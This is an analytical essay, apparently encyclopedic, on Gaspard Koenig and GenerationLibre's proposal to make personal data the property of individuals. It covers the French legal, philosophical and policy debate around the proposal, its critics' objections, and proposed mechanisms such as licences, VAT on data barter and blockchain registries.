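# Gaspard Koenig and GenerationLibre's proposal for property rights over personal data

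## Koenig's proposal and the reasoning behind it

Gaspard Koenig, born in Paris in 1982, is a French philosopher, essayist and novelist. In 2013 he founded GenerationLibre, a think tank independent of political parties that campaigns for liberalism in the European sense, meaning free markets and people's freedom to live as they choose. On 25 January 2018 GenerationLibre (2018) proposed that all citizens should become the sole owners of their personal data, free to sell them to a company such as Facebook or to keep them and pay for the service. The idea is called *patrimonialité des données* in French, from *patrimoine*, the whole of a person's assets.

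*Mes data sont à moi* ("My data are mine", 2018), a report of about 150 pages, makes the case for the proposal. Lucas Léger, the think tank's research director, and Isabelle Landreau, a lawyer at the Paris bar, wrote it with a law professor, a cybersecurity engineer and a marketing researcher. According to a notice at the front, the contributors do not necessarily endorse one another's parts. Koenig wrote the foreword and the introduction, and the philosophical argument is his.

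The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 25 May 2018, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes location data and online identifiers, and Mey (2019) points out in *Les données personnelles, une richesse encore longtemps sans maitres*, a law thesis on the proposal, that a cookie may be enough to single somebody out. The definition therefore covers what a company records about people as well as what they type in themselves. The CNIL, an independent data protection authority, enforces the regulation in France. The GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased and the right to obtain their data and move them to another service, known as portability, among other rights, but it does not make anybody the owner of the data.

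French law follows Roman law in dividing ownership into three powers: *usus*, the right to use a thing; *fructus*, the right to draw income from it; and *abusus*, the right to dispose of it. The owner of a flat, for example, may live in it, let it, and sell or demolish it. Koenig wants all three powers to apply to personal data. In a 2018 op-ed, he put selling data for profit under *fructus* and reserved *abusus* for destroying it, whereas in the classical scheme an outright sale is *abusus* and only something like rent is *fructus*.

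### From unread terms to ownership

Koenig begins by arguing that clicking "OK" is not the informed consent that the law requires. He concludes from a 2008 study by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University that an average American accepts nearly 1,500 sets of terms a year and would need 76 days to read them. PayPal's terms are longer than *Hamlet*. Users also cannot negotiate the terms. LinkedIn's, as he summarises them, gave the company an irrevocable, worldwide and perpetual right to copy, use and resell whatever its users entrusted to it. When Facebook altered what 700,000 people saw in order to study their emotions, it could point to a clause allowing research. French lawyers call a contract like this *léonin*, because one side takes the lion's share.

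This is his best-supported premise, but it also creates a problem for his remedy, because people who want to sell their own data will face contracts too. He answers that intermediaries would bargain for millions of users at once, much as collecting societies do for composers.

Koenig accepts the economist Jean Tirole's observation that platforms pay for data with free services, but he objects to the terms of the trade. Someone who posts on Facebook every two minutes gets more or less the same service as someone who never posts, which Koenig calls a crude, "pre-capitalist" barter. Facebook, meanwhile, was making more than $4 billion in profit a quarter. Koenig also relies on a 2012 Boston Consulting Group forecast that Europeans' personal data would be worth €1,000 billion, or 8% of European GDP, by 2020. That figure must cover far more than what platforms take from their users, since Facebook's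 worldwide profits came to about $16 billion a year at the rate Koenig quotes.

Koenig says that personal data are *res nullius* until a platform collects them. This is the Roman term for a thing without an owner, such as a wild animal, which belongs to whoever takes it first. The platform then turns the data into a database, which intellectual property law protects, so only the platform has a property right.

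The description of personal data as a *res nullius*, a thing without an owner, is fair as economics but loose as law. Someone who takes a *res nullius*, such as a wild deer, becomes its owner without needing its consent. But a company that collects personal data in the European Union needs a lawful ground, such as consent, and the person keeps rights against the company afterwards. GenerationLibre itself praised the GDPR for treating companies as "guardians" of data and not as owners.

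The argument depends most on its last premise, that there is no control without possession. Koenig writes that we can only truly choose to give what we own, and he quotes the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon on property as the greatest revolutionary force in existence. Julien Aubert, a member of parliament, offered a counterexample in the discussion that follows the debate between Bellanger and Koenig (2018) in *Données personnelles*. A landlord may not enter a flat even when the tenant has stopped paying, so the tenant controls access without owning the flat. Koenig replied that he agreed privacy and property were different things, and that some privacy rights could stay outside the market altogether. But this implies that control is possible without ownership, so the case for ownership has to rest on what it adds to such rights, which is mostly a price.

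### The Softian bargain

Koenig calls the present arrangement the *pacte softien*, or "Softian bargain", a blend of the words "software" and "Faust". He finds five one-sided clauses in it.

The cultural clause is that people see what they already wanted to see, because Google ranks results by their past searches. Under the social clause, platforms attract users with convenience and then impose their own norms on them. Koenig's example is Facebook's ban on nudity, which extended to a painting by Courbet. The economic clause values every user at zero, though some produce masses of data and others almost none. The political clause is that people can still disconnect now, but governments could later make smart meters, linked GPS systems or health bracelets compulsory for the public good. Koenig calls the fifth clause, the legal one, fundamental because it is hard to say what privacy a person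 has left when any start-up can buy files on their tastes, travels and love affairs.

Ownership would affect these clauses unevenly. It directly addresses the economic clause and would give people one more way to refuse under the legal one. On the political clause, Koenig makes the interesting argument that a State that wanted citizens' data would have to expropriate them, as it does with land, and so justify itself before a judge. The cultural clause is harder to address. Koenig thinks data ownership could "crack open" filter bubbles, but a user who sells a search history to Google will presumably get the same personalised results as before, plus a little money. Who owns the data also makes no difference to whether Facebook takes down the Courbet.

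### Three ways to run a pasture

Koenig likens the web to a common pasture where several herds graze, each without regard for the others, until they exhaust the grass. He uses this analogy to compare three remedies for the problem, known as the tragedy of the commons.

The State can seize the common pasture and hand out plots. For data, this would mean a national agency that pools and encrypts everyone's information, then lets chosen companies use it. Koenig calls this "digital communism" and says it would give the central power extravagant means of control. He associates it with Pierre Bellanger, the founder and head of the radio station Skyrock, who advocates "digital sovereignty". The label does not fit Bellanger well. In his debate with Koenig, he said that data should belong neither to the State nor to a collective body. He wants undivided co-ownership (*indivision*), in which everyone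 shares the whole and keeps individual rights in it. He said he had favoured private ownership in a 2014 book but changed his mind because data about one person nearly always reveal something about others. Koenig's suspicion is still partly justified, because Bellanger also wants public authorities to control the encryption, with an agency like the CNIL deciding when companies may consult profiles.

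The State can also leave data without an owner and regulate those who use it. Koenig calls this approach "personalist" because it protects data through rights attached to the person. It rests on "informational self-determination", a principle of the German constitutional court that each person should decide how others use their data. The European Commission and the CNIL have both adopted this principle. Koenig objects that every new right brings new obligations and lawsuits, which slow innovation without giving users any real guarantee or payment.

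Koenig proposes giving each person ownership of their data, to keep or to trade. He says this "completes and in a sense founds" the rights-based approach rather than replacing it. GenerationLibre's *RGPD* (2018), published two days before the GDPR took effect, explained how. It argues that the right to demand erasure of data already gives people *abusus*, and that the rights to recover and transfer data give them *usus*, the right of use. Ownership would add the missing *fructus*, the right to profit from the data. This argument depends on Koenig's narrow sense of *abusus*. If the term also includes the power to give something up permanently, the GDPR grants at most half of it, because people who have handed over data can still ask for its deletion.

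Koenig has not been consistent about which rights would survive. In the op-ed, owners could destroy their data "without any fancy 'right to be forgotten'". In the debate with Bellanger, he counted the right to be forgotten and portability among the fundamental rights that nobody may bargain away, with the market operating on top of them. The second version is easier to reconcile with European law. Under it, a buyer would never own the data outright, and Koenig conceded in the debate that he had in mind something closer to the assignment of a copyright.

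The pasture is a poor model of data. Grass that one flock has eaten is gone for the next, whereas anyone can copy digital goods almost endlessly and at almost no cost, as Annales des Mines' *Propriété et gouvernance du numérique* (2022) notes in its opening. Ten companies can use the same browsing history without depleting it. Koenig partly admits this when he describes an economy based on the "near-infinite availability of raw material". Without scarcity there is no tragedy of the commons, so the usual reason for dividing a commons into plots doesn't apply.

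Privacy can be used up, because each further company that learns of a person's illness makes it less of a secret. The analogy with a common pasture is therefore somewhat stronger if the grass stands for privacy. But property rights protect privacy less well than fences protect a field, since a person who has sold a copy of their data cannot take it back or see who copies it next.

Koenig's other comparison, with intellectual property, is stronger. Like data, ideas do not wear out, yet the law lets people own some of them. The standard reason is that authors and inventors would produce less if anyone could copy their work for free. This does not apply to data that people generate just by moving around with a phone. The remaining argument is that ownership would give people bargaining power, because they could withhold their data unless they got something in return.

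### Labour or capital

The French report presents itself as continuing an American argument. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist described by La Vie des idées (2013) as the father of the concept of virtual reality, published *Who Owns the Future?* in 2013. He coined the phrase "siren servers" for platforms that lure users with free services. He later wrote "Should We Treat Data as Labor?" with the economist E. Glen Weyl and other academics, proposing that web companies pay people for the use of their data. Léger and colleagues write in their summary that this paper sets out the principles of the change GenerationLibre wants.

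Three months later, in the English edition, *My data are mine*, Léger, Landreau and colleagues (2018) argued that data are capital and not labour because "they effortlessly emanate from self-owned individuals". The French summary had already promised each user "a real capital". Lanier and Weyl, however, use "data as capital" in their paper for the practice they criticise, in which companies treat data as a by-product that they are free to collect and own, and so overlook the people who make them.

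Koenig has called the difference between treating data as property and treating it as labour "essentially just semantics", and he is partly right. He imagines a nearly continuous stream of tiny payments for fresh data, which would look much like a wage to the person receiving it. He even suggested a union of "producer-consumers" to negotiate with Facebook, an idea typical of those who treat data as labour.

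Whether data are called labour or capital matters more once people can sell them outright. Pay for labour depends on contribution, so it favours people who do something useful, such as labelling images or correcting translations, and a worker has new labour to sell next year. The return on capital goes to whoever owns it, and the owner may let, sell or bequeath it, all of which Koenig lists as options for data. A student who sold her data for good at twenty would have no claim on what a company earned from them when she was forty. Treating data as capital also covers data that take no effort to produce, such as a record of where someone slept, which it would be strange to call work. This last point is decisive for Koenig because he derives the right to sell from self-ownership, John Locke's idea that every man has a property in his own person, and people own themselves whether or not they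 make any effort.

### The campaign and what became of the argument

Koenig took the proposal to Facebook before it was public. On 16 January 2018 he met Laurent Solly, the company's director for France and southern Europe, at the offices of the magazine *Le Point*, which printed the exchange on the day the report came out. In *Kœnig-Solly : à qui appartiennent nos data ?* (Durand-Parenti, Grallet and Parrino, 2018), Solly said that Facebook did not own the data on its platform and used them with users' permission. Koenig answered that users did not own them either.

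Solly then argued that raw data have little value until a company builds a service people want. Koenig replied that nobody sells a single grain of wheat, yet a tonne of wheat has a price. Solly also said that selling data means losing control of them, and that a market in data was not viable, except "perhaps in fifty years". Koenig compared the argument about control to the medieval Church's ban on lending at interest, which he described as a way for the powerful to keep others out of business in the name of their dignity. On viability, he said people had also told Mark Zuckerberg that Facebook was impossible. Neither of these last two replies answers Solly's objections. A seller does give up some control, whatever the Church's motives were, and Facebook's success is not evidence that a different market would be viable.

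Koenig was more persuasive on inequality. A lorry driver's location is worth more to the navigation service Waze than that of a philosopher who drives occasionally, so people with higher incomes would not necessarily earn more from their data. But the lorry driver may be less able to afford to refuse to sell.

Koenig wrote that the report had "prompted a fierce public debate", and other sources show that people at least argued about it. The trade journal Revue Banque cited the report as a sign of how topical the question was, along with two opponents of data ownership, Mounir Mahjoubi, then the junior minister for digital affairs, and Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, then head of the CNIL. On 9 February 2018 the jurist Lionel Maurel wrote in *Libération* that ownership would itself create a feudal relation between users and platforms. The *Revue de presse de l'April pour la semaine 7 de l'année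 2018* (2018), a free-software association's digest, reprinted the passage. Koenig used the same image to argue for ownership. His op-ed for the syndication service Project Syndicate, which the *Irish Examiner* headlined *We are all digital serfs, but the time is ripe for revolution*, likened users to medieval French serfs, who had no property rights.

In April 2019 parliament debated a tax on the revenues of large digital companies, known as the GAFA tax after Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple. During the debate a member proposed an amendment on data ownership, then withdrew it. GenerationLibre's *Propriété des Data* (2019) called data ownership a third way between China and the United States.

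The think tank's second report, *Aux data, citoyens !*, by Léger and the economist Pierre Bentata, followed in September 2019. The 2018 introduction had been about plunder and a fair share, but the new report focused mainly on users who say they value privacy and behave online as if they did not. In the foreword, Maxime Sbaihi blamed the lack of a price signal, arguing that people who cannot see what their data are worth unknowingly sell their privacy cheaply. The report presented two models to correct this. In the contractualist model, users pay each service with data or money. In the proprietarist model, they keep their data in a wallet and authorise each use.

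The same year, Koenig published *La fin de l'individu* ("The End of the Individual"), a book about artificial intelligence and free will. He told ForkLog, in *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia*, that he had travelled from Cambridge to Shanghai and Tel Aviv and conducted 125 interviews for it. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2021), in *Gaspard Kœnig, La fin de l'individu*, identifies three main theses: companies use AI to steer people without forcing them; art, law and markets will lose their point if individuals no longer decide for themselves; and China, Europe and the United States are responding in very different ways. Data ownership is not among these theses, but the worry behind the book is the same one in the cultural clause of the Softian bargain. The op-ed had already linked that worry to data ownership, which it presented as a defence of individuality against "dataism", the historian Yuval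 Noah Harari's term for the surrender of free will to algorithms.

On 20 May 2026, Génération Libre (2026) again called for a property right over personal data, this time in the Civil Code, and cited the 2018 report as its precedent. Its reasoning had changed again and now focused on data leaks, which companies and public bodies were reporting to the CNIL at a rate of 24 a day. Under the proposal, people who owned their data, unlike those who only hold GDPR rights, would get compensation directly from whoever lost it. Grégory Lenne wrote the new paper. The announcement does not mention Koenig or show whether he still holds this view.

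## Objections to selling personal data, and the replies

### The person is not for sale

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, rejected data ownership in a September 2014 study of digital technology and fundamental rights, more than three years before GenerationLibre proposed it. In *Question écrite n° 66606*, Philippe Le Ray, a member of the Assemblée nationale, noted that the study advised against bringing personal data under property law, and asked what the government intended. In his introduction to the report by Léger and colleagues, Koenig quotes the study's reason, which was that ownership would mean "relinquishing the logic of protection". He takes "protection" to mean the State's protection of the individual.

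Koenig thinks an older argument lies behind this phrase. French law treats the human person as *indisponible*, outside commerce, so whatever stems from the person should stay off the market too. He says the Conseil d'État only implied this, but the CNIL has stated it openly. The CNIL's annual report, *Bilan d’activité 2017* (2018), describes personal data as part of "the very essence of the person" and therefore not freely transferable. The national human rights commission, CNCDH (2018), also titled a section of its opinion on privacy "Non patrimonialisation des données personnelles".

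In a debate with Koenig, Bellanger compared data with blood. After the First World War made transfusion common, French jurists defined blood as a "self outside the self", and people in France donate it rather than sell it. Koenig recalled that Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, then president of the CNIL, had told him more bluntly that if people start selling their data, they will end up selling their kidneys. Her comparison overstates the physical loss, since someone who sells a browsing history still has it, but neither a data sale nor a kidney sale is easy to undo.

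Koenig gives four replies to the Conseil d'État. The first is that people deserve a fair share of the huge profits companies already make from their data. He finds it strange to invoke people's dignity as a reason for paying them nothing. He said in the debate that anyone who really believed data must not be monetised would have to ban Facebook.

Koenig's premise here has gained some official support. Wery (2026), in *Un réseau social n’est pas « gratuit » si l’utilisateur paye avec ses données*, reports that an advocate general at the EU Court of Justice, whose opinions do not bind the court, thinks personal data can constitute payment. Some French jurists, including the technology lawyer Alain Bensoussan, go further and favour ownership. The most practical legal argument for ownership is that people who trade data already use the language of property. Griguer (2018), in *La propriété des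 données à caractère personnel*, observes that data brokers sign contracts of sale, and that in 2013 France's highest civil court considered the sale of a file of personal data, which presupposes that somebody owned the file.

That ruling supports Koenig less than it appears to. The owner was the business that held the file, and the court annulled the sale because the file broke data protection law. The rights of the people in the file therefore limited what its owner could do with it. Payment also doesn't require ownership, since a model can charge a fee for posing without selling her face.

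On control, Koenig repeats his premise that people can only truly choose to give what they own. In the debate he added that property is the only right that really allows people to stay out of the market. This is wrong, because inalienable rights protect that choice more reliably. For example, nobody has to resist offers for their vote in a country that forbids selling votes.

Koenig's third reply is that a mature society should trust its citizens to use their data intelligently. He accused the Conseil d'État of protecting people against themselves, as in its 1975 decision on compulsory helmets and seat belts. He also cited basic income experiments in India, in which people who might be unable to read used the money to pay off debts, repair roofs and send their children to school. But those people could see what a new roof would do for them, whereas someone selling a location history has to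 guess what unknown companies will infer from it years later. Koenig's own case begins with people who accept terms they have not read. He also wants the State to ensure that people are informed and contracts are not one-sided, which brings back much of the protective reasoning he criticised.

The last reply draws on Locke's argument that people own themselves and so may sell what comes from them. To illustrate what happens without such ownership, Koenig cited John Moore, a leukaemia patient whose doctors developed a valuable cell line from his body. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California held that Moore had no property right in his cells, though he could seek compensation on other grounds. Koenig says that replacing "plasma" with "data" in the judges' opinions produces today's arguments against him. The case shows that a rule against ownership can restrict the patient while others profit,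 but also that a person can have a claim against those who profit without owning what they took.

In the 2018 introduction, however, Koenig says there is no need to open this "sensitive debate". He argues that data, like ideas, come from a person but are separate from that person, and that intellectual property law already covers ideas. Copyright actually covers the form an author gives to an idea, and patents cover inventions, but this does not affect his point that if data are separate from the person, selling them is not selling part of oneself.

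This fallback fits awkwardly with self-ownership, because it makes data saleable by detaching them from the person, whose claim to be the seller rests on a connection to them. Locke connected people to things outside themselves through labour. He argued that people own their work, and so own what they make by working on the world. An author can use that argument, but it is hard for Léger and colleagues to use it because they say that data emanate from people without effort. When a phone network records where somebody is sleeping, the operator does all the work. Griguer notes that the company that analyses and enriches data creates their value, and compares this with the rules that give employers ownership of certain inventions by their staff. The fallback and self-ownership are not contradictory, but Koenig needs a further reason why the person described, and not the company that made the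 record, should be the first owner.

### Selling for good

The CNIL agrees with much of Koenig's diagnosis. It accepts that there is a real imbalance between individuals and the companies that process their data, and that free services can reasonably seem a poor return for that data. But in her foreword to the annual report, Falque-Pierrotin called data ownership an "illusion". She said it "would only deepen the imbalance" and weaken the new European model, which includes a right to portability and collective legal actions.

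Mounir Mahjoubi, the junior minister for digital affairs, made a similar argument at a public debate on 13 March 2018. According to a summary by Syntec Numérique, the trade association that organised the debate, he said that it was essential for people to control their data, but that this did not mean owning them, and that control would come from learning and greater public awareness. Koenig said at the same event that control without ownership was illusory, the same criticism his opponents made of ownership. Falque-Pierrotin and the rest of his panel, who included a member of parliament and the head of information systems at the Paris public hospitals, preferred to focus on making the GDPR work.

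Mahjoubi's remark, at least as summarised, is more a position than an argument. The CNIL argues that people who had sold their data could not revoke their consent, so they would no longer be free to decide how others used the data.

Suppose a woman with diabetes gives a company two years of glucose readings and later wants them erased. If the company relies on her consent, the GDPR lets her withdraw it at any time. She can then demand erasure, unless an exception applies, such as one for certain scientific research. Withdrawal stops further use based on that consent but does not make the company's earlier use unlawful. If she had sold the readings outright under ordinary property law, she would have no more say over them than over a car she had sold, and the buyer could invoke its own property right against her. The CNIL feared that this would make other safeguards ineffective, including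 the duty to justify a purpose before collecting data and the right to object.

In the discussion after Koenig's debate with Bellanger, Alain Grangé-Cabane, a member of the Conseil d'État, asked him whether someone who sells data also sells the right to be forgotten, the right to correct the data and the right to consent to later uses. Koenig first answered with his criticism of paternalism, and Grangé-Cabane told him twice that this was not the question. Koenig then cited John Stuart Mill's view that people cannot sell themselves into slavery, and said that for the same reason they cannot sell the power to consent. He said that exactly what they would transfer was an open, technical question, but he had in mind a copyright-style assignment.

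A licence of this kind escapes the CNIL's objection only if the person can end it early. Someone who grants a five-year licence and has to wait until it expires has less protection than the GDPR gives her now. If she can cancel at any time, she keeps that protection, but the licence is then close to paid GDPR consent, and companies will pay less for data that they may have to delete next week. French copyright law offers a compromise by letting authors withdraw a work after assigning the rights, provided that they first compensate the other party. Applied to health data, this rule would work badly for those who most needed the money, because they would have to repay it before regaining their privacy.

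Bellanger raised a different problem with licences. Under the GDPR, people consent to specific purposes, so a company that wanted to use the data for another purpose, or sell them to a buyer who did, would have to ask the person again. If every buyer resold to three more companies, 364 companies would hold the data after five rounds of resale. Bellanger thought that nobody could study all those companies, and that people would click "OK", as they already did with the consent requests that followed the GDPR.

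To save people from answering thousands of requests, Koenig proposes smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. These could enforce a simple instruction such as "never to insurers". Bellanger replied that people would then be parties to contracts they knew nothing about, executed by machines someone else had designed. They would also have to decide in advance about buyers and uses they had not heard of, which is hard to reconcile with specific consent.

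### Unequal bargaining

Griguer's argument lends some support to Lionel Maurel's warning of a new feudalism. Since the major services have become almost essential, she expects they would replace their privacy policies with a clause granting them a free licence to users' data in exchange for the service. Users would nominally own their data but still receive no money.

The CNIL made a more general version of the argument. Buyers of data are large and fairly concentrated, while sellers are numerous and scattered. The market will eventually transfer the data to whoever can profit most from them, regardless of who owns them at first. Large numbers of people already consent to the use of their data, so the CNIL expected large numbers to sell their data too.

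The CNIL's general claim that property rights benefit the strongest is too sweeping. Land also tends to move to those who can profit from it, and the people who sell it may do well. That depends on the price, which depends on whether buyers compete and whether sellers can afford to wait. The CNIL has a good case on both points, and on the small value of one person's data.

Bellanger predicted that a market in personal data would lead to a monopoly. He relied on Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users. If so, adding one user to a network of 10 raises its value by 21, from 100 to 121, while adding one to a network of 1,000 raises its value by 2,001. The largest holder of data can therefore outbid everyone else for each new piece until it owns all the data.

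The arithmetic is right, but the law is about networks of users, and data do not always follow it. The millionth record of the same kind usually improves a statistical estimate far less than the hundredth. A person can also sell copies of the same data to several companies, so the highest bidder would have to buy exclusivity to shut out the others. It might want to do so because, as Jean-Claude Seys, the president of the Institut Diderot, suggests in his preface to the debate, data may be worth less as more organisations hold them.

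Koenig believes that ownership would increase competition, because people could withhold their data and take them to new companies. His best example is myCO, a data cooperative he belonged to. Members pool their data, and companies have to buy from the cooperative, which sells only what its members have agreed to sell. Members share the dividends equally and have one vote each. A large enough cooperative could refuse Facebook's terms in a way that no single user can. But Koenig wanted a market to pay people precisely for what they contributed, which equal dividends don't do, and myCO operated without the property right he proposed.

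Inequality among sellers is harder for Koenig to answer. Under his scheme, people who do not want to hand over their data would pay for services with money instead. He conceded that privacy would become negotiable, and that people without money might be unable to defend theirs. He answered with another of his proposals, a universal basic income. This could work in principle, since people with a secure income have less reason to sell, but it makes a reform of data law depend on a much larger reform of the welfare state. Without a basic income, privacy would cost poor people a bigger share of their income than it would cost rich people.

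Koenig thought that some of the resistance came from a French, Judeo-Christian distaste for money. After he presented the idea on *Quotidien*, a popular television programme, many viewers wrote in to ask where they could collect the money. He took this as evidence that the money matters to people who do not have enough of it. It surely does, but critics of the proposal worry about these same people.

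In the debate, Julien Aubert took up the example of the lorry driver from Koenig's exchange with Facebook's French director. He pointed out that a driver has little bargaining power against Google, and might discover years later that his data had helped build the artificial intelligence that replaced him. A fair price on the day of the sale would not have covered that loss.

### Data about several people

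In the debate, Bellanger compared personal data to a ball of wool, which unravels when someone pulls on one end. He said people imagine it instead as a bag of marbles, from which they can take one without disturbing the rest. If so, a right to sell one's own data would also let people sell some of other people's data.

A group photograph is the easiest case for Koenig. He expects facial recognition to let each person in it choose whether to be identified and, if so, whether to earn something from it. Software can blur one face and leave the others. But to recognise anyone who has refused, it must first scan their face and compare it with a reference, so people would have to supply biometric data in order to refuse.

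A contact list is hard to divide into individual property. If a phone holds 300 contacts, each number belongs to someone other than the phone's owner, and the fact that two people know each other concerns both of them. If the owner can sell the list without the contacts' consent, 300 people lose control over their details. If each contact has to agree, the owner must negotiate with 300 people over a list that is probably worth very little. Koenig hopes that smart contracts will assign each person's rights precisely, but someone would still have to decide who owns the shared information before software could apply that rule.

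Even a clear rule on selling genetic test results would leave somebody worse off. The CNIL calls genetic data "pluripersonal" because they also concern a person's ancestors and descendants. A woman who sells her results reveals something about her brother's risk of inherited disease, and she cannot mask the part of her genome that she shares with him. The rule must either let him veto the sale, which gives him control over information about her body, or let her sell information about his. Bellanger used this example carelessly when he said that publishing one genome reveals 99% of everyone else's. The part that all humans share reveals nothing about any particular person, and the danger to relatives comes from the small part that varies.

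Individual consent under the GDPR has some of the same problems, since a person can agree to a genetic test without asking the family. But consent does not give the company ownership of the data. The company still has duties, and relatives whom the data identify may have rights. Koenig's location data would show whom he lives with, whom he visits and probably who his doctor is, although he said he could not see how they would reveal anything about anyone but himself.

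In Bellanger's most difficult example, volunteers let researchers compare their supermarket receipts with their medical records, and the researchers find that a certain pattern of shopping goes with a higher risk of colon cancer. An insurer then charges more to a stranger who shops that way. The stranger had no stake in the volunteers' data, so neither dividing ownership among the volunteers nor getting their consent would have helped. Only a rule about what insurers may do with such predictions would protect the stranger.

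### Holding data in common

The essayist Ariel Kyrou, who was in the audience, proposed treating data as a commons, which he described as a community with a resource and a way of governing it. Koenig had no objection to commons, but he argued that people need to own something before they can pool it, as the members of myCO do.

The CNIL's alternative, which it calls "citizen portability", does not require people to own their data. Groups of people would use their GDPR right to obtain their data and pass it to public bodies for purposes of general interest. At the March 2018 event, the law professor Célia Zolynski imagined people contributing data in this way to improve a public service, take part in scientific studies or test how an algorithm behaves. Citizen portability would cover less data than Koenig's plan, because it applies to the data people have provided and not to everything a company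 has inferred about them. It also would not pay them. The CNIL relies on collective actions to obtain money for people, but these compensate for harm and do not share out profits.

Bellanger thought a commons would need more trust than people have in one another. He preferred *indivision*, the joint ownership French heirs enter when they inherit a house together, because its legal rules work even when some of the owners are crooks. He also said he would rather trust the French State, which he can influence with his vote, than the American one, where his data are. Koenig again answered with expropriation. He preferred its legal limits to a common good that might leave the State in control of everything.

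The French Civil Code treats *indivision* as temporary and generally allows any co-owner to demand a division of the property. Heirs who fall out can sell the house and split the money, but Bellanger's central argument is that nobody can divide data this way. He would need a permanent form of co-ownership, and he did not explain how its millions of members would make decisions.

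## How ownership, sale and payment would work

The 2018 report is far more specific about individual ownership than Bellanger was about joint ownership, but its contributors contradict one another. Nicolas Binctin, who teaches law at the University of Poitiers, argues that French law already lets people own their data. Isabelle Landreau wants to amend the law so that they can. Léger and colleagues write in their summary that no legal system in the world has a proper ownership right over personal data.

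### Possession as title

Binctin compares personal data to inventions. An inventor can patent a new process, keep it secret and rely on ordinary property law, or publish it for anyone to use. Binctin thinks personal data can fall under ordinary property law, as a secret process does. Where no special law such as copyright applies, the general law of property does, and under Article 2276 of the Civil Code a person who possesses a movable thing counts as its owner.

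Possession has two elements. The *corpus* is the possessor's control and economic use of the thing, and the *animus* is the will to hold it as one's own. A woman who records her blood pressure in a locked file has the *corpus* because she can keep others out and could sell the readings. Binctin presumes the *animus*, that she wants to keep them. She therefore owns the readings and may sell them or rent them out for as long as she keeps them secret or controls access. If someone copies the file, she still has the original, so Binctin rules out a prosecution for theft. He thinks she could sue to recover the data or bring a case for breach of trust.

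Binctin acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether Article 2276 covers intangible things. Even if it does, his argument works for the locked file but not for most of the data Koenig complains about. For example, a video company logs what each user watches and when they pause. The company creates the log on its own servers, controls access to it, makes money from it and clearly means to keep it. The user may never see it. By Binctin's test, the company possesses the log and so owns it.

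Binctin comes close to accepting this. He writes that whoever collects data can control them, and that anyone with access may freely collect data that are neither secret nor controlled. He adds that collecting personal data requires the person's agreement and is wrongful against their wishes. The man can therefore refuse at the start, but agreeing to a log doesn't make him its possessor. Under the possession argument, Google would own much of what it records with permission, the opposite of what GenerationLibre wants.

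### Three legal forms

The report sorts data into three categories. Primary data include a person's name, address, health and religion, and come from the person or from a connected device the person controls, such as a blood pressure monitor. Generated data are what websites, shops and internet providers collect with cookies and other trackers, such as buying habits and viewing logs. Aggregated data, such as a forecast of next month's audience, are what companies produce by analysing generated data in bulk, which no private citizen could do alone.

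Landreau says in one passage that citizens own all three kinds of data because they supply the raw material. But in her most detailed scheme, a few pages later, she claims only primary and generated data for them. The narrower claim is easier to defend. A forecast built from ten million viewing logs has ten million suppliers, and supplying the raw material does not make them owners of the forecast, any more than selling wheat makes a farmer the owner of the bread.

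Landreau suggests three ways to fit ownership into intellectual property law. One is to let people register their data as a trademark, in the form of a name, a pseudonym or a number such as an IP address or health card number. An insurer, for instance, would then need a licence and would pay according to the volume of data and how it used them. Landreau admits that registration fees would favour people who can afford them, and that a trademark stays fixed while personal data keep changing. She does not mention a worse problem, which is that trademark registers are public, so registering a health card number would publish it.

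Landreau's second form treats data as a "work of the mind" under copyright. She would add a "right of digital collection" to authors' existing rights, and companies would pay users a percentage or a fixed sum. But copyright requires originality, which she concedes is hard to find in a telephone number. She thinks this form is attractive only for organising how companies use data, for example through a collecting society.

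The third form treats each citizen as the creator of a database. Platforms already have protection for databases that required a substantial investment. Landreau would extend it to people whose activities generate usable data, arguing that their investment is "human". This stretches the meaning of "investment" a long way, since it counts everyday life as one. The company that gathers and organises the data would presumably still qualify, leaving two owners with competing claims.

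Landreau works out this third form step by step. A woman who wants to earn money from data on her supermarket purchases, for example, first declares to the CNIL that a data-management company may exploit this category of data for a specific purpose, such as research on eating habits. She then signs a licence that limits the use in time and quantity. When a request arrives, she receives an alert and ticks a box to accept. The company resells the use of her data to a platform through a smart contract, which records the category and purpose in encrypted form. The platform pays the company, which passes on a micropayment to her that reflects the value of the use. The CNIL checks that the platform does only what it declared. If the platform does anything else, she can suspend or withdraw permission.

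Landreau says that the system of declarations to the CNIL "has proved itself". But in her chapter on the GDPR, she explains that the regulation moves away from such declarations and makes companies responsible for demonstrating that they comply. Her scheme would bring declarations back and have millions of individuals make them, under the supervision of an authority that opposes data ownership. The only drawback she names is a serious one, that the mass of data from connected objects would become unmanageable.

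### VAT on free services

In the next chapter, Binctin sets individual micropayments aside. He argues that a search engine already provides a service in exchange for data, so paying users as well would imply that their data are worth more than the service. He considers this possible but too complex to establish and put into practice. He also thinks the value lies in the mass of data, and that the public should therefore receive its share collectively.

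Binctin proposes charging value added tax (VAT) on the barter of services for data. French law imposes VAT on services supplied in return for something of value, which need not be money. A social network would have to declare a value for the service it supplies in return for data and pay VAT on it in the user's country. Binctin leaves the details to the European Union, but suggests that the taxable value could depend on the categories of data and on whether the service uses cookies or behavioural analysis. Location data, for example, would count for more than age. He expects the tax to reduce the platforms' "amazing margins" and to help services that charge money, whose customers already pay VAT.

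Binctin's plan to tax the barter is probably the most practical proposal in the report, although somebody would still have to value the barter. It also doesn't depend on data ownership. A plumber who mends a lawyer's sink in return for legal advice has made a taxable exchange, though nobody owns the advice. But the money would go to the State, and users would get no new control over their data. Koenig ends his introduction to the same report with the hope that "it will be Facebook that is paying us". The notice at the front explains how both ideas could appear in the report, but does not reconcile them.

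### Blockchains and smart contracts

In the part on technology, Lucas Léger and the cybersecurity engineer Gérard Peliks return to individual payments and propose recording transactions on a blockchain, a register that many computers copy and that is very hard to alter. Its blocks are too small to hold everybody's data, so the data would stay with the owner or with an intermediary they call a "digital data retailer". The blockchain would store only a hash and a date.

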